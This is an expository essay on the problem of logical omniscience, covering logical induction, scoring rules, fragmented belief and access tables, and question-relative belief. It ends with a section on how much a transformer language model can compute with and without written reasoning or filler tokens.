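Ola needs nearly two minutes to find out whether 6,299 is prime, but she can have a reasonable opinion much sooner. Of the 9,000 four-digit numbers, 1,061 are prime, so she could start out about 12% confident. Each time she divides by a prime and finds a remainder, she rules out some numbers that are not prime, and her confidence should rise:

| Primes tried | Time | Four-digit numbers left | Share of them that are prime |
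|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 seconds | 9,000 | 12% |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 4,500 | 24% |
| 2, 3 | 10 seconds | 3,000 | 35% |
| 2, 3, 5 | 15 seconds | 2,400 | 44% |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 20 seconds | 2,057 | 52% |

In Soysal's model, Ola does not believe at any of these times that 6,299 is prime, because she is still more than a minute away from an answer. But the bets she should accept differ from row to row.

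Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. Since 6,299 is prime, "1 + 1 = 2" entails that it is, and Ola would have to be as sure that 6,299 is prime as that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace this observation to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Later authors suggested that the requirement should apply only once someone has proved that A entails B, but this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

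The requirement comes from an argument that a rational person never sets betting prices that let a bookmaker take her money for certain. We can think of her probability for a sentence as the price at which she would buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If Ola sells a share in "6,299 is prime" for 24 cents, anyone who knows that the number is prime gains 76 cents without risk, so only a logically omniscient person is safe from every such bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues set a weaker requirement that considers only opponents with limited computing time and lets a reasoner lose money to them as long as the losses do not grow without limit.

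### Prices, theorems and traders

In their model, a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 each day on every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Meanwhile a deductive process, similar to a slow theorem prover, adds theorems to a list. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem that can be proved from the Peano axioms in at most n characters. The reasoner can use the list to revise its prices.

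A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at these prices. Its orders can depend on all the prices so far, including today's, and it can sell shares it does not own. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

We value a trader's holdings on day n, in dollars, under every assignment of true or false to the sentences that respects "and", "or", "not" and "if" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. A reasoner that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

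Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 30, the trader has risked at most $15 by then, and from that day on each share is certain to be worth $1. By day 1,000 the trader has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000. Its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so these prices violate the criterion.

Traders can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B, and a share costs 20 cents for A and 30 cents for B. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of them is true however we assign truth values to the unsettled sentences, so the shares are worth at least $10. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep such prices forever.

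### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, and they describe an algorithm for one. In a simple case, one trader buys and sells shares in one sentence. Suppose the trader buys when the price is below 60 cents, sells when it is above, and trades less the closer the price is to 60. The algorithm can set the price to exactly 60 cents, where the trader does nothing and so gains nothing. If the trader instead buys at every price, the algorithm can set the price to $1, because no share is ever worth more than that.

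This works only if the trader's orders change gradually with the price. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share in the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever the price is below 50 cents, and sell one at any other price. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the share pays $1; otherwise, the sentence is false and the share pays nothing. The trader therefore profits at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring orders to be continuous functions of the prices. If a trader's orders change continuously from buying to selling, there must be a price at which it does neither.

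When there are many sentences to price, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm searches through prices until it finds some at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains add up to at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1.

To deal with every trader at once, the algorithm combines them into a single one:

1. It goes through a list of all efficiently computable traders and includes the first n of them on day n.
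2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and limits each copy's trades so that it can never lose more than its budget.
3. It multiplies the trades of the k-th trader's copy with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds everything up.
4. It looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, one of its copies would make unlimited profit, even after the multiplication. All the other copies together can lose at most $2, so the combined trader would make unlimited profit too. But the combined trader can never gain more than $1 in total, so no trader on the list exploits the prices.

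### Theorems priced before their proofs

The most important property here is what Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If a program can write down the nth theorem in a sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in time polynomial in n, then the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1 as n grows. For example, after some day, the price of φₙ on day n is always above 99 cents. This holds no matter how long the theorems' proofs are.

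Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms do not prove that it always does. One can still prove each instance by running the program. Suppose the deductive process needs 2ⁿ days to do this for input n. For input 40, that is about 1.1 trillion days, but the sentence "the output for input 40 is 0, 1 or 2" takes a moment to write down.

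If the price of the n-th sentence on day n kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share at one of these drops, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never have more than 90 cents at risk. The inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so the drops must eventually stop. By day 1,000,000, the deductive process has confirmed only the first 19 instances. If the inductor has learned the pattern by then, its price for the millionth instance is already close to $1.

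Garrabrant and colleagues compare assigning probabilities before a proof is found to how the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy worked together. Ramanujan often stated results without proof, and Hardy tried to verify them. After enough of them turned out to be correct, Hardy had reason to trust the next claim before checking it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a sentence is not a theorem, its price settles below $1. So the price of the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input settles below $1, though it may still be high. The price of each new instance, when its turn comes, still gets closer and closer to $1. No computable method whose probabilities are logically consistent in the limit can use confirmed instances to become certain, in the end, of every true generalization of this kind.

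The same approach applies to whether programs ever stop running, a question no algorithm can answer in every case. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) consider a sequence of programs that one can write down efficiently. If they all stop, the price of "the n-th program stops" on day n tends to $1. If none of them ever stops, this may be impossible to prove from the axioms, but the price of "the n-th program stops within f(n) steps" on day n still tends to $0 for any computable function f.

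### Could the inductor be proving the theorems itself?

The model does not limit how much the inductor computes in a day, so its prices might be high because it has proved the theorems itself, faster than the deductive process. Critch's slides on the result, *Logical Induction*, give an example that helps to address this possibility. For any computable function f, there are sentences G(1), G(2), … such that G(n) is equivalent to "there is no proof of G(n) with f(n) characters or fewer".

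If the axioms are consistent, G(n) has no proof of f(n) characters or fewer. Such a proof would make G(n) false and would let us prove "not G(n)", so the axioms would be inconsistent. But G(n) has a longer proof, which goes through every string of up to f(n) characters and shows that none is a proof of G(n). Writing down G(n) itself takes little time, so provability induction applies, and the price of G(n) on day n tends to $1.

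Since f can be any computable function, we can choose one that exceeds the total number of steps the inductor has taken by the end of day n. The inductor then has no time even to write out a proof of G(n) from the axioms, so its confidence in G(n) must come from something other than a proof.

The argument two paragraphs back is a much shorter way to see that every G(n) is true. But it assumes that the axioms are consistent, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they cannot prove. If we added this assumption as an axiom, the sentences would have short proofs, so this is another case where the length of a proof depends heavily on the proof system.

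### Digits that look random

Provability induction does not cover sequences in which some sentences are true and others false. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digits of π as an example. Their n-th sentence says that the digit of π at the position given by the Ackermann function of n is a 7. In its usual version, the function is 61 for n = 3, and for n = 4 it has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The positions have to grow quickly because if the n-th sentence were about the n-th digit, a trader could calculate that digit on day n.

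Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no efficient method, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, can pick out infinitely many of these sentences about π among which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. They prove that, under this assumption, the price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. If the price repeatedly fell to 8 cents, a trader could buy each time and gain an average of 2 cents per share, because about one share in ten would pay $1. If it repeatedly rose to 12 cents, a trader could profit by selling. In either case, the trader has to wait for earlier bets to be settled before making many new ones, to limit its possible losses.

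Each of these sentences is either provable or refutable, so its own price eventually goes to $1 or $0. The inductor's price is 10 cents only while it cannot determine which. Similarly, if the slow program gave some other output on one input in a hundred, with no pattern an efficient method could detect, the price of the n-th instance would tend to 99 cents.

### What prices add to steps and times

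The millionth instance of the general claim about the slow program may need a derivation far longer than any limit n we would give a reasoner. In Bjerring and Skipper's model, an agent who has checked only a few inputs and does not believe the general claim cannot derive that instance, even though the agent can have good reason to be confident of it. We could add a rule to R that infers the next instance from enough confirmed ones, but this rule could lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and the model would not represent that risk.

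If the program outputs 3 on only one input, the inductor may still be almost certain, when it reaches that input, that the output is not 3. Provability induction allows this because it permits any finite number of mistakes. The person who answered "yes" to p₁₀₀₀ after looking only at the ends of the chain took a similar risk of being wrong. A probability at least shows how large the reasoner thinks that risk is.

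Soysal's model has less trouble with missing derivations, since a local algorithm can output "yes" based on a pattern. But the model allows only three answers. Suppose the question in Parikh's blackboard game, with its $1 prize and $10 penalty, is whether a certain distant digit of π is not 7. At 90% confidence, answering "yes" earns an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $10 = −$0.10, so "don't know" is better. If the question is whether at least one of two such digits is not 7, confidence should be about 99%, and "yes" earns an average of $0.89. With a $5 penalty, "yes" would be the better answer to both questions.

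So whether a player should say "yes" depends on the stakes as well as on what she has worked out. An algorithm that returns only "yes", "no" or "?" has to build in a particular level of risk. We could avoid this by letting the local algorithm return a probability within ε. This keeps the time limit and lets us describe Ola's progress with 6,299.

We could count a sentence as an outright belief if its probability is at or above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the caretaker is 97% confident of each of her four original beliefs. The chance that p or p → q is false is at most 6%, so she should be at least 94% confident of q. Similarly, she should be at least 91% confident of r and 88% confident of s. She must therefore believe q and r but may not believe s, even if she sees every implication immediately.

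The collapse argument does not apply to belief in this sense, because each premise adds a little doubt. But this alone does not solve the problem of logical omniscience. A caretaker with fully consistent probabilities would be certain of every logical truth, and if she were certain of her four beliefs, she would also be certain of s. Logical inductors avoid this because their probabilities become fully consistent only in the limit.

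### What the guarantees leave out

The theorems apply to prices in the long run and don't constrain the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. We could set the price of "1 + 1 = 3" to $1 for the first trillion days, and the inductor would still meet the criterion.

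There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price takes to get close to $1. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its price against these bounds for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence were a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If not, its price would settle below $1 and eventually violate one of the bounds. But no program can determine, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem, so the supposed program cannot exist.

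Gödel considered the claim that, for every n, at least one digit between the n-th and n²-th digits of π is not 0. He wrote that the probability of this claim tends to 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. According to MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017), the logician George Boolos asked at what n this probability would exceed 0.999. The logical induction criterion does not determine that n.

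The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it searches blindly through possible prices, and its combined trader includes every efficient strategy on the list, most of which are worthless. It has no way to prioritize sentences, so someone who needed to know about one number could not direct it to that number. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly, but whose idea of weighing the advice of many experts is common in machine learning. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the work was done, suggests that logical induction could similarly lead to practical methods.

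### Scoring methods on a class of questions

MacFie instead assesses a method for producing probabilities by how well it does on a whole class of questions, which makes it possible to compare reasoners without waiting for the long run. He argues that we cannot usefully assess a probability for one mathematical question in isolation, because the best answer is the truth, and some program prints it without any reasoning.

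He does this with scoring rules. One of them, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. We then fix how much computation a method may use and look for the method with the lowest average score. Applied to the question of whether a randomly chosen four-digit number is prime, this gives:

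| Method | Divisions needed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| Always say 12% | 0 | 0.104 |
| Say 0% if the number is divisible by 2, otherwise 24% | 1 | 0.090 |
| Say 0% if it is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, otherwise 44% | up to 3 | 0.066 |

If Ola has 5 seconds, enough for one division, the best of these methods gives 24% for 6,299. This lets us judge an opinion held on a particular day, but only by judging the method that produced it.

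Which method scores best depends on the class of questions and on how often each one comes up. MacFie acknowledges that people may disagree about which class a question belongs to. Scoring each method on its worst case avoids having to choose the frequencies, but then the best method is to assign 50% to every question, unless one can solve the problem exactly. MacFie also leaves out sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, because nobody could settle a bet on them. Logical inductors assign probabilities to those sentences too.

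For a finite class, a method can also do well by memory alone. Someone who had memorized all 1,061 four-digit primes would get a perfect score without dividing anything. To find out how good an opinion a method could produce in 5 seconds, we have to exclude such methods, for example by limiting how much a program can store. Judging Ola's opinions doesn't require this, because we only have to score the method she uses.

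## Information reached by one question and not by another

Soysal's model measures how long an agent takes to say whether a sentence is true. But how fast people reach the same information can also depend greatly on the question they are answering. In a phone book that lists 10,000 people by name, someone looking for a name can open the book in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain it, and repeat, which takes at most 14 looks. Someone who has only a number may have to read all 10,000 entries to find whose it is. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, note that hackers in the early 1980s therefore prized reverse phone books, which listed the same entries by number.

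Human memory has similar limits. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. But if someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't answer. If we say simply that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer the second question, and if we say that he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can't answer the first.

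### Access tables

Elga and Rayo propose to list what information an agent has available for each question or task. They call the question or task an elicitation condition, and the list an access table. One of their examples is a puzzle: is there an English word that ends in the letters MT? There is, namely "dreamt". Many people need a while to find it, although they have long known how to spell it. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in MT, they could have replied that they knew that already. A small access table for someone who is still stuck might look like this:

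| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Writing "dreamt" in a letter | "dreamt" ends in MT |
| Answering "Does 'dreamt' end in MT?" | "dreamt" ends in MT |
| Answering "Which English word ends in MT?" | nothing relevant |

When she solves the puzzle, information she already had becomes available for a new purpose. To predict what she will do, we find the row for her situation and assume that she acts to satisfy her desires given the information in that row. It doesn't matter whether she stored the information or works it out on the spot. Elga and Rayo borrow Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and does not care whether the shop has it in stock or prints it on demand.

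The rows can also cover tasks that involve no question. Stalnaker's shrewd but inarticulate chess player may leave his knight where it is because moving it would expose his queen, but he may be unable to say what is wrong with moving it. Two rows can contradict each other. To turn a bicycle right, a rider typically starts by steering left. Competent cyclists use this information whenever they turn, but most say the opposite when they explain how to ride.

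In another example, a witness picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. An access table distinguishes her from a second witness who picks out beardless men but helps to draw bearded ones. Saying that she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he did not would be just as true of the second witness.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, where the rows contain probabilities, Elga and Rayo (2021) suggest that we ascribe a belief to someone if her whole table predicts behaviour sufficiently like that of a person with the belief. They reject the simpler rule that people believe whatever appears in at least one row. While the puzzle solver is stuck, her row for the puzzle assigns a low probability to the correct spelling of "dreamt", so on that rule she would be confident both that this is the spelling and that it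 isn't.

One could try to avoid tables by saying that Jack forms his belief only when he hears his neighbour's name, much as Bjerring and Skipper say that a question can prompt an inference. Elga and Rayo reply that something in Jack's memory must explain why one question has this effect and the other does not. We would have to mention the questions again to describe what that is.

### Failures of deduction without impossible worlds

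*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses a mistake of his own that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1982. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel (by "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees). These beliefs could not all be true, because the three margins add up to 60 degrees and the two directions differ by 90. Lewis explained that one fragment of his beliefs contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He relied on different fragments in different situations, so he never used all three beliefs at once.

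The caretaker could miss a consequence in the same way. Suppose that when she checks the pipes, she has the information that it froze and that if it froze, a pipe has burst. When she checks the boiler room, she has the information that a burst pipe floods the cellar and that a flooded cellar puts the boiler out. The first row entails that a pipe has burst, and the second entails that if a pipe has burst, the boiler has gone out. Neither row alone entails that the boiler has gone out, so she can miss this even though each row describes a set of ordinary possible worlds and contains everything it entails.

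Logical truths need a different treatment, because they are true at every possible world and so belong to every row. Elga and Rayo say that people in such cases lack information about sentences. In some possible worlds, people use the word "and" differently, so that "it is sunny and windy" is true and "it is sunny" is not. A competent agent has to rule out such worlds only when she is attending to the sentences involved. Each obvious entailment is therefore in some row of her table, but no single row has to contain them all.

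Elga and Rayo use a bet to show how such an agent reasons. Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but he doesn't see this at first, and the bet looks good to him if he thinks the sentence is more than 5% likely to be true. He decides to think it over, one part at a time. For example, he recognizes that "either it is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny" is true exactly when "it is sunny" is. Each result becomes available in every row of his table, and eventually he gives the whole sentence a probability of zero and declines the bet. Elga and Rayo treat the decision to keep thinking as a choice like any other, so it is rational for Watson to keep thinking if he expects more from it than from betting right away.

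### When one row contains all the premises

This explanation works only if the premises are in different rows. Suppose the caretaker has all four of her beliefs in mind when someone asks about the boiler. Her row for that question then entails that the boiler has gone out, no matter how long she would need to work that out.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes a similar objection from Soysal about chess. A player can have all the rules and the whole position available for the one task of winning the game, and still miss a winning move. It seems ad hoc to insist that her beliefs must be fragmented whenever this happens. Schwarz adds that people can typically put two or three facts together but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. Elga and Rayo could say that the caretaker has not yet worked out how the word "if" applies to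 her sentences. That reply is less convincing for Schwarz's own chess mistake, since he was not unsure about any words.

The objection applies even to Lewis's example. If the street runs east–west and the railway is parallel to it, the railway does not run north–south. A fragment that contains the first two claims therefore also contains the claim that the railway does not run north–south, and there should be some situation in which Lewis acts on that claim. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* points out that there may be no such situation. If he were standing on the railway and wanted to see the rest of it, he might always walk north or south.

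The same article adapts an objection from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang. Suppose an agent finds it obvious that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, but misses that s₁ entails s₃. If one row contains the first two entailments, it also contains the third. Elga and Rayo could place the first two in separate rows, but in the model of Watson's reasoning every result spreads to every row. Someone who had checked each step of a long proof separately would then have to see that the premises entail the conclusion. Elga and Rayo call this a toy model, assume perfect memory for simplicity, and say that a more general version would probably not update every row. That version would have to specify which rows to update.

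### What makes one table the right one

An access table records that Jack cannot get from the apartment to the name, but not why. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave the mechanism open so that they can say two creatures with very different minds have the same information available for the same purpose. They ask only that the table cover as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible while remaining reasonably systematic. A table with a separate row for every situation would only list what the agent does.

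Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, objects that beliefs would then be too unpredictable. If Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they keep her healthy, her belief explains her diet only if it reliably guides what she eats. On Elga and Rayo's view, it does so under conditions that we have to specify separately, and these need not have anything to do with beans or health. The objection seems right about new situations. For example, we can't tell from Jack's answers to the two questions whether he could pick his neighbour's name from a list of tenants, so we would have to test him and add a row.

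*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* instead explains limited access by how a system processes its representations. It describes a machine that receives two formulas and transforms the first by an inference rule. If the machine reaches the second formula in time, it reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it stops. Suppose each step takes 3 seconds and the machine has 5 seconds. It can report that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, but not that s₁ entails s₃, because that takes two steps and so 6 seconds. We don't need to divide the machine's beliefs into fragments to explain this. The explanation is much like Soysal's for the bus driver, who can answer about each route in time but not about both.

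Some information is never available for any task. In Stalnaker's machine with component C, component A registers whether the first number is even. But the machine gives the same signal for two even numbers as for two odd ones, so nothing it does depends on whether the first number is even. If this information were in a fragment, it would guide the machine's behaviour in at least some situation, but it never does because of how the machine is wired.

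The article still defines access relative to a condition and a kind of behaviour, so one can keep access tables as a record of what an agent can do and look to the mechanism for an explanation. The article presents this as showing what a solution to the problem of logical omniscience would have to include, not as a solution itself.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek tries to make access more predictable by including the question in the belief. On his view, we believe answers to questions, and we act on an answer when a choice raises its question. Choosing a wine to go with dinner, for instance, raises the question of what is for dinner. Formally, a question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. A choice raises a question if each option has the same value at every world within a given cell.

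In Hoek's version of the puzzle, a sphinx offers to make Tom rich if he can name an English word that ends in MT. He fails, and that night he writes "dreamt" in a letter home. The question "How do you spell 'dreamt'?" divides possible worlds by the spelling of one word, while "Which English words end in MT?" divides them by which words have that ending. Tom can answer the first question but not the second. We can therefore predict that he will spell "dreamt" correctly whenever he needs to write it, but will fail to name it when the sphinx asks.

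According to Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, the philosopher Seth Yalcin thinks we miss consequences of our beliefs because we have limited resources and cannot represent every distinction between possible worlds. The resources a question requires are measured roughly by the number of bits, or yes-or-no distinctions, needed to separate its possible answers. A yes-or-no question requires 1 bit, and a question with 1,000 possible answers requires about 10. Kipper and colleagues object that this is often the wrong measure. "What is the position on the chessboard?" requires about 133 bits, yet a player can answer it by looking. "Is there a forced checkmate?" requires only 1 bit, but the player's method of answering it may take far too long.

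Hoek's theory also has a problem with logical omniscience. He counts one question as part of another if every complete answer to the larger question settles the smaller one. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?", so anyone who believes that the date is 5 July also believes that the month is July. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *Idle Questions*, apply this to Chip, who knows that the security code on his debit card is 107. Every possible code is either prime or not, so "Is the code prime?" is part of "What is the code?" Hoek's theory therefore implies that Chip believes his code is prime and, for the same reason, that it is the 28th prime.

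A second principle says that if someone believes an answer to a question and an answer to part of it, she believes the combination as an answer to the larger question. In Hoek's main example, Juliet finds a note with a phone number on it. She can read only the last four digits, 6300, and recognizes the number as Romeo's. Later, in a phone booth, she dials 212-529 and cannot remember the rest. Kipper and colleagues point out that she has a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?" and also believes that the number ends in 6300, which answers part of that question. By Hoek's principle, she should know the whole number.

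The problem remains even if the only question she faces in the booth is what the last four digits are. If she has any belief about that, for instance that they are not 0000, the same principle implies that she believes they are 6300. This is a serious problem because Hoek uses the case to motivate his theory.

### Circumstances and algorithms

Kipper and colleagues agree that questions matter, but treat them as one of several circumstances that affect what information a person can reach. Chip may recognize his code in a multiple-choice test but be unable to write it on a blank line. He may also recall it on an ordinary day but not under stress or with loud music playing. The question "What is the code?" has the same possible answers each time, so a theory that considers only the question cannot explain these differences.

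In their own account, each belief comes with a set of normal circumstances. In these circumstances, the agent faces a decision with some options and a time limit, and her algorithm either chooses an option in time or does nothing. She believes a sentence if, in all its normal circumstances, her algorithm avoids every bad option given the information associated with the sentence. An option is bad if some other option is never worse and sometimes better. The normal circumstances for "107 is prime" plausibly include someone asking whether 107 is prime when she wants to answer correctly, so she does not believe it if she can't say "yes" in time.

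The algorithm can also explain why people who hold one belief often hold another. Most people check whether 294 is divisible by 6 by checking whether it is divisible by 2 and by 3, so those who believe it is divisible by 6 usually also believe it is even. Someone who had memorized the multiples of 6 might believe that 294 is divisible by 6 without believing that it is even.

Kipper and colleagues do not give a general rule for which circumstances are normal. Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H if normal circumstances include only questions that mention her, but not if they include a request for the name of the person who lives there. Choosing the rows of an access table raises a similar difficulty. Kipper and colleagues' account does at least refer to an algorithm, which we could study to find out why Jack fails to name her.

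### A time limit for each question

In Soysal's model, Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H if he can quickly confirm that sentence. But the sentence contains the name that he can't produce when someone asks for it. Suppose we ask him three questions and set the threshold at 5 seconds:

| Question | Time Jack needs | Within 5 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| "Does Beatrice Ogden live in 23-H?" | 1 second | yes |
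| "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" | 2 seconds | yes |
| "Who lives in 23-H?" | no answer after ten minutes | no |

All three questions concern the same fact, so whether Jack has access to it within 5 seconds depends on which question he has to answer. Raising the threshold to a minute would not change this.

The amount of calculation needed also depends on the question. Ola needs 169 divisions to find the factors of 1,022,117, but only one multiplication to check them if the question supplies them.

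A question can supply a missing premise. "Some English word ends in MT" follows in one step from "'dreamt' is an English word that ends in MT". Someone who can't think of such a word would accept the second sentence at once, but she doesn't think of it until someone asks about "dreamt". So what she can work out in a limited number of steps also depends on the question, because the question affects which of her beliefs she starts from.

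## What a language model can work out with and without written reasoning

Researchers test what a language model can work out in limited time by measuring how often it is right, and how this changes when it can do more computation before answering. The speed of a model that answers without reasoning tokens doesn't show which questions are hard for it. People usually take longer over harder questions, but such a model does about as much computation for "Is 7 prime?" as for "Is 6,299 prime?". If it can't work out the answer, it may give a wrong one just as fast.

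### Seconds, operations, layers and tokens

We could measure a model's time in seconds, in arithmetic operations, in layers that have to run one after another, or in reasoning tokens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, study DeepSeek V3, a model with about 60 layers that uses about 37 billion parameters (learned numbers) for each token. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose DeepSeek V3 gets a question of 20 tokens. It could answer at once, answer at once after someone has added 300 tokens of dots to the question, or write 300 reasoning tokens first:

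| How the model answers | Arithmetic operations | Layers in sequence | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.5 trillion | 60 | 0 |
| At once, with dots after the question | 24 trillion | 60 | 0 |
| After written reasoning | 24 trillion | 18,060 | 300 |

Dots and reasoning tokens take the same amount of arithmetic, because the model runs 320 tokens through its layers either way. But the dots add very little waiting time, because a computer can process them at the same time as the question. It has to produce reasoning tokens one at a time, since each depends on the one before. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, timed seven models on prompts that contained the whole question twice. The answers took no longer than when the question appeared once, except that Anthropic's models were slower on very long prompts.

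A model that answers after 300 dots takes little time and goes through few layers in sequence, but it does a lot of arithmetic. The time also depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is, so Leviathan and colleagues advise caution about their own timings.

### Why a forward pass has a fixed depth

Most language models are transformers. At each layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers for every token from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that information can therefore travel only one layer at a time. In a 60-layer model, a sequence of calculations within a single pass can run through at most 60 layers, however long the text is. A longer text only adds calculations in parallel.

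A reasoning token adds depth because the model's output from the top layer goes back into the bottom layer. Once the model has written "the singer is John Lennon", it can use all 60 layers again to look up something about Lennon. Only the choice of token goes back to the bottom layer. DeepSeek V3 chooses from about 129,000 tokens, so each one can carry about 17 bits.

Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a related measure, the longest sequence of calculations that does not pass through readable text. For the model that writes 300 reasoning tokens, this sequence is still about 60 layers long, although the longest sequence including text is 18,060 layers.

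### What reasoning tokens make possible in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, examine how much written reasoning helps as inputs get longer. The transformer stays the same, while the number of reasoning tokens can grow with the input length n:

| Reasoning tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
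| about log n | only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| about n | at least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The circuits' size can grow polynomially with the input, and each gate can read any number of inputs and compute "and", "or", "not", or whether most of the inputs are true.

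In a general version of the caretaker's problem, a model is given many conditionals, such as p → q, and must determine whether s follows from p. This is like checking whether one can drive from p to s along one-way streets. No transformer can solve this problem for inputs of every length n without reasoning tokens, or with only about log n of them, but a number proportional to n² is enough. If the conditionals can have several premises, as in "if a and b, then c", a number polynomial in n is enough.

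The two negative results assume that certain classes of problems are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. They also assume that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer is limited to a number of digits that grows only like log n. The positive results require an idealized form of attention (the mechanism through which a token uses earlier tokens) and a small change to how layers rescale their inputs. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

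Filler text, such as the row of dots, does not have the same effect as written reasoning. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers of fixed depth with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. According to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), such tokens let a model do more computation in parallel but don't let it take more steps in sequence.

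All these theorems, like the tests of Artemov and Kuznets, are about what happens as inputs grow. A particular 60-layer model might handle every chain of conditionals up to some considerable length, and we need experiments to find that length.

### How many steps fit into one pass

He and colleagues used a task in which each step depends on the one before. An object can have 60 different orientations. Each question gives the starting orientation and a series of rotations and asks for the final one. Guessing is right about 1.7% of the time.

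They first trained small transformers on an abstract version of this task, supplying the correct intermediate result at every position. Without reasoning tokens, two-layer models could track about 8 rotations, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110.

These models solve tasks whose derivations have many more steps than the models have layers. They could do this by combining neighbouring rotations in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 rotations. The rounds of step logic save steps in the same way. If the transformers work this way, their depth limits the number of rounds, and the derivation length overstates how hard the task is for them.

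Other small models learned to write down the result after each rotation, and they were right every time for up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is no better than guessing. Models that learned to write down only some of the intermediate results also did no better than guessing. Where the gaps between written results were short, limited depth alone can't explain the failure, because a four-layer model can track about 30 rotations in one pass after suitable training.

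Large models do much worse at this task without reasoning. He and colleagues described the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, no model was right more than 3% of the time, even for four rotations, half as many as the two-layer models could track. They did just as badly on two easier versions, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve for any number of rotations. With full reasoning, the largest model got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight.

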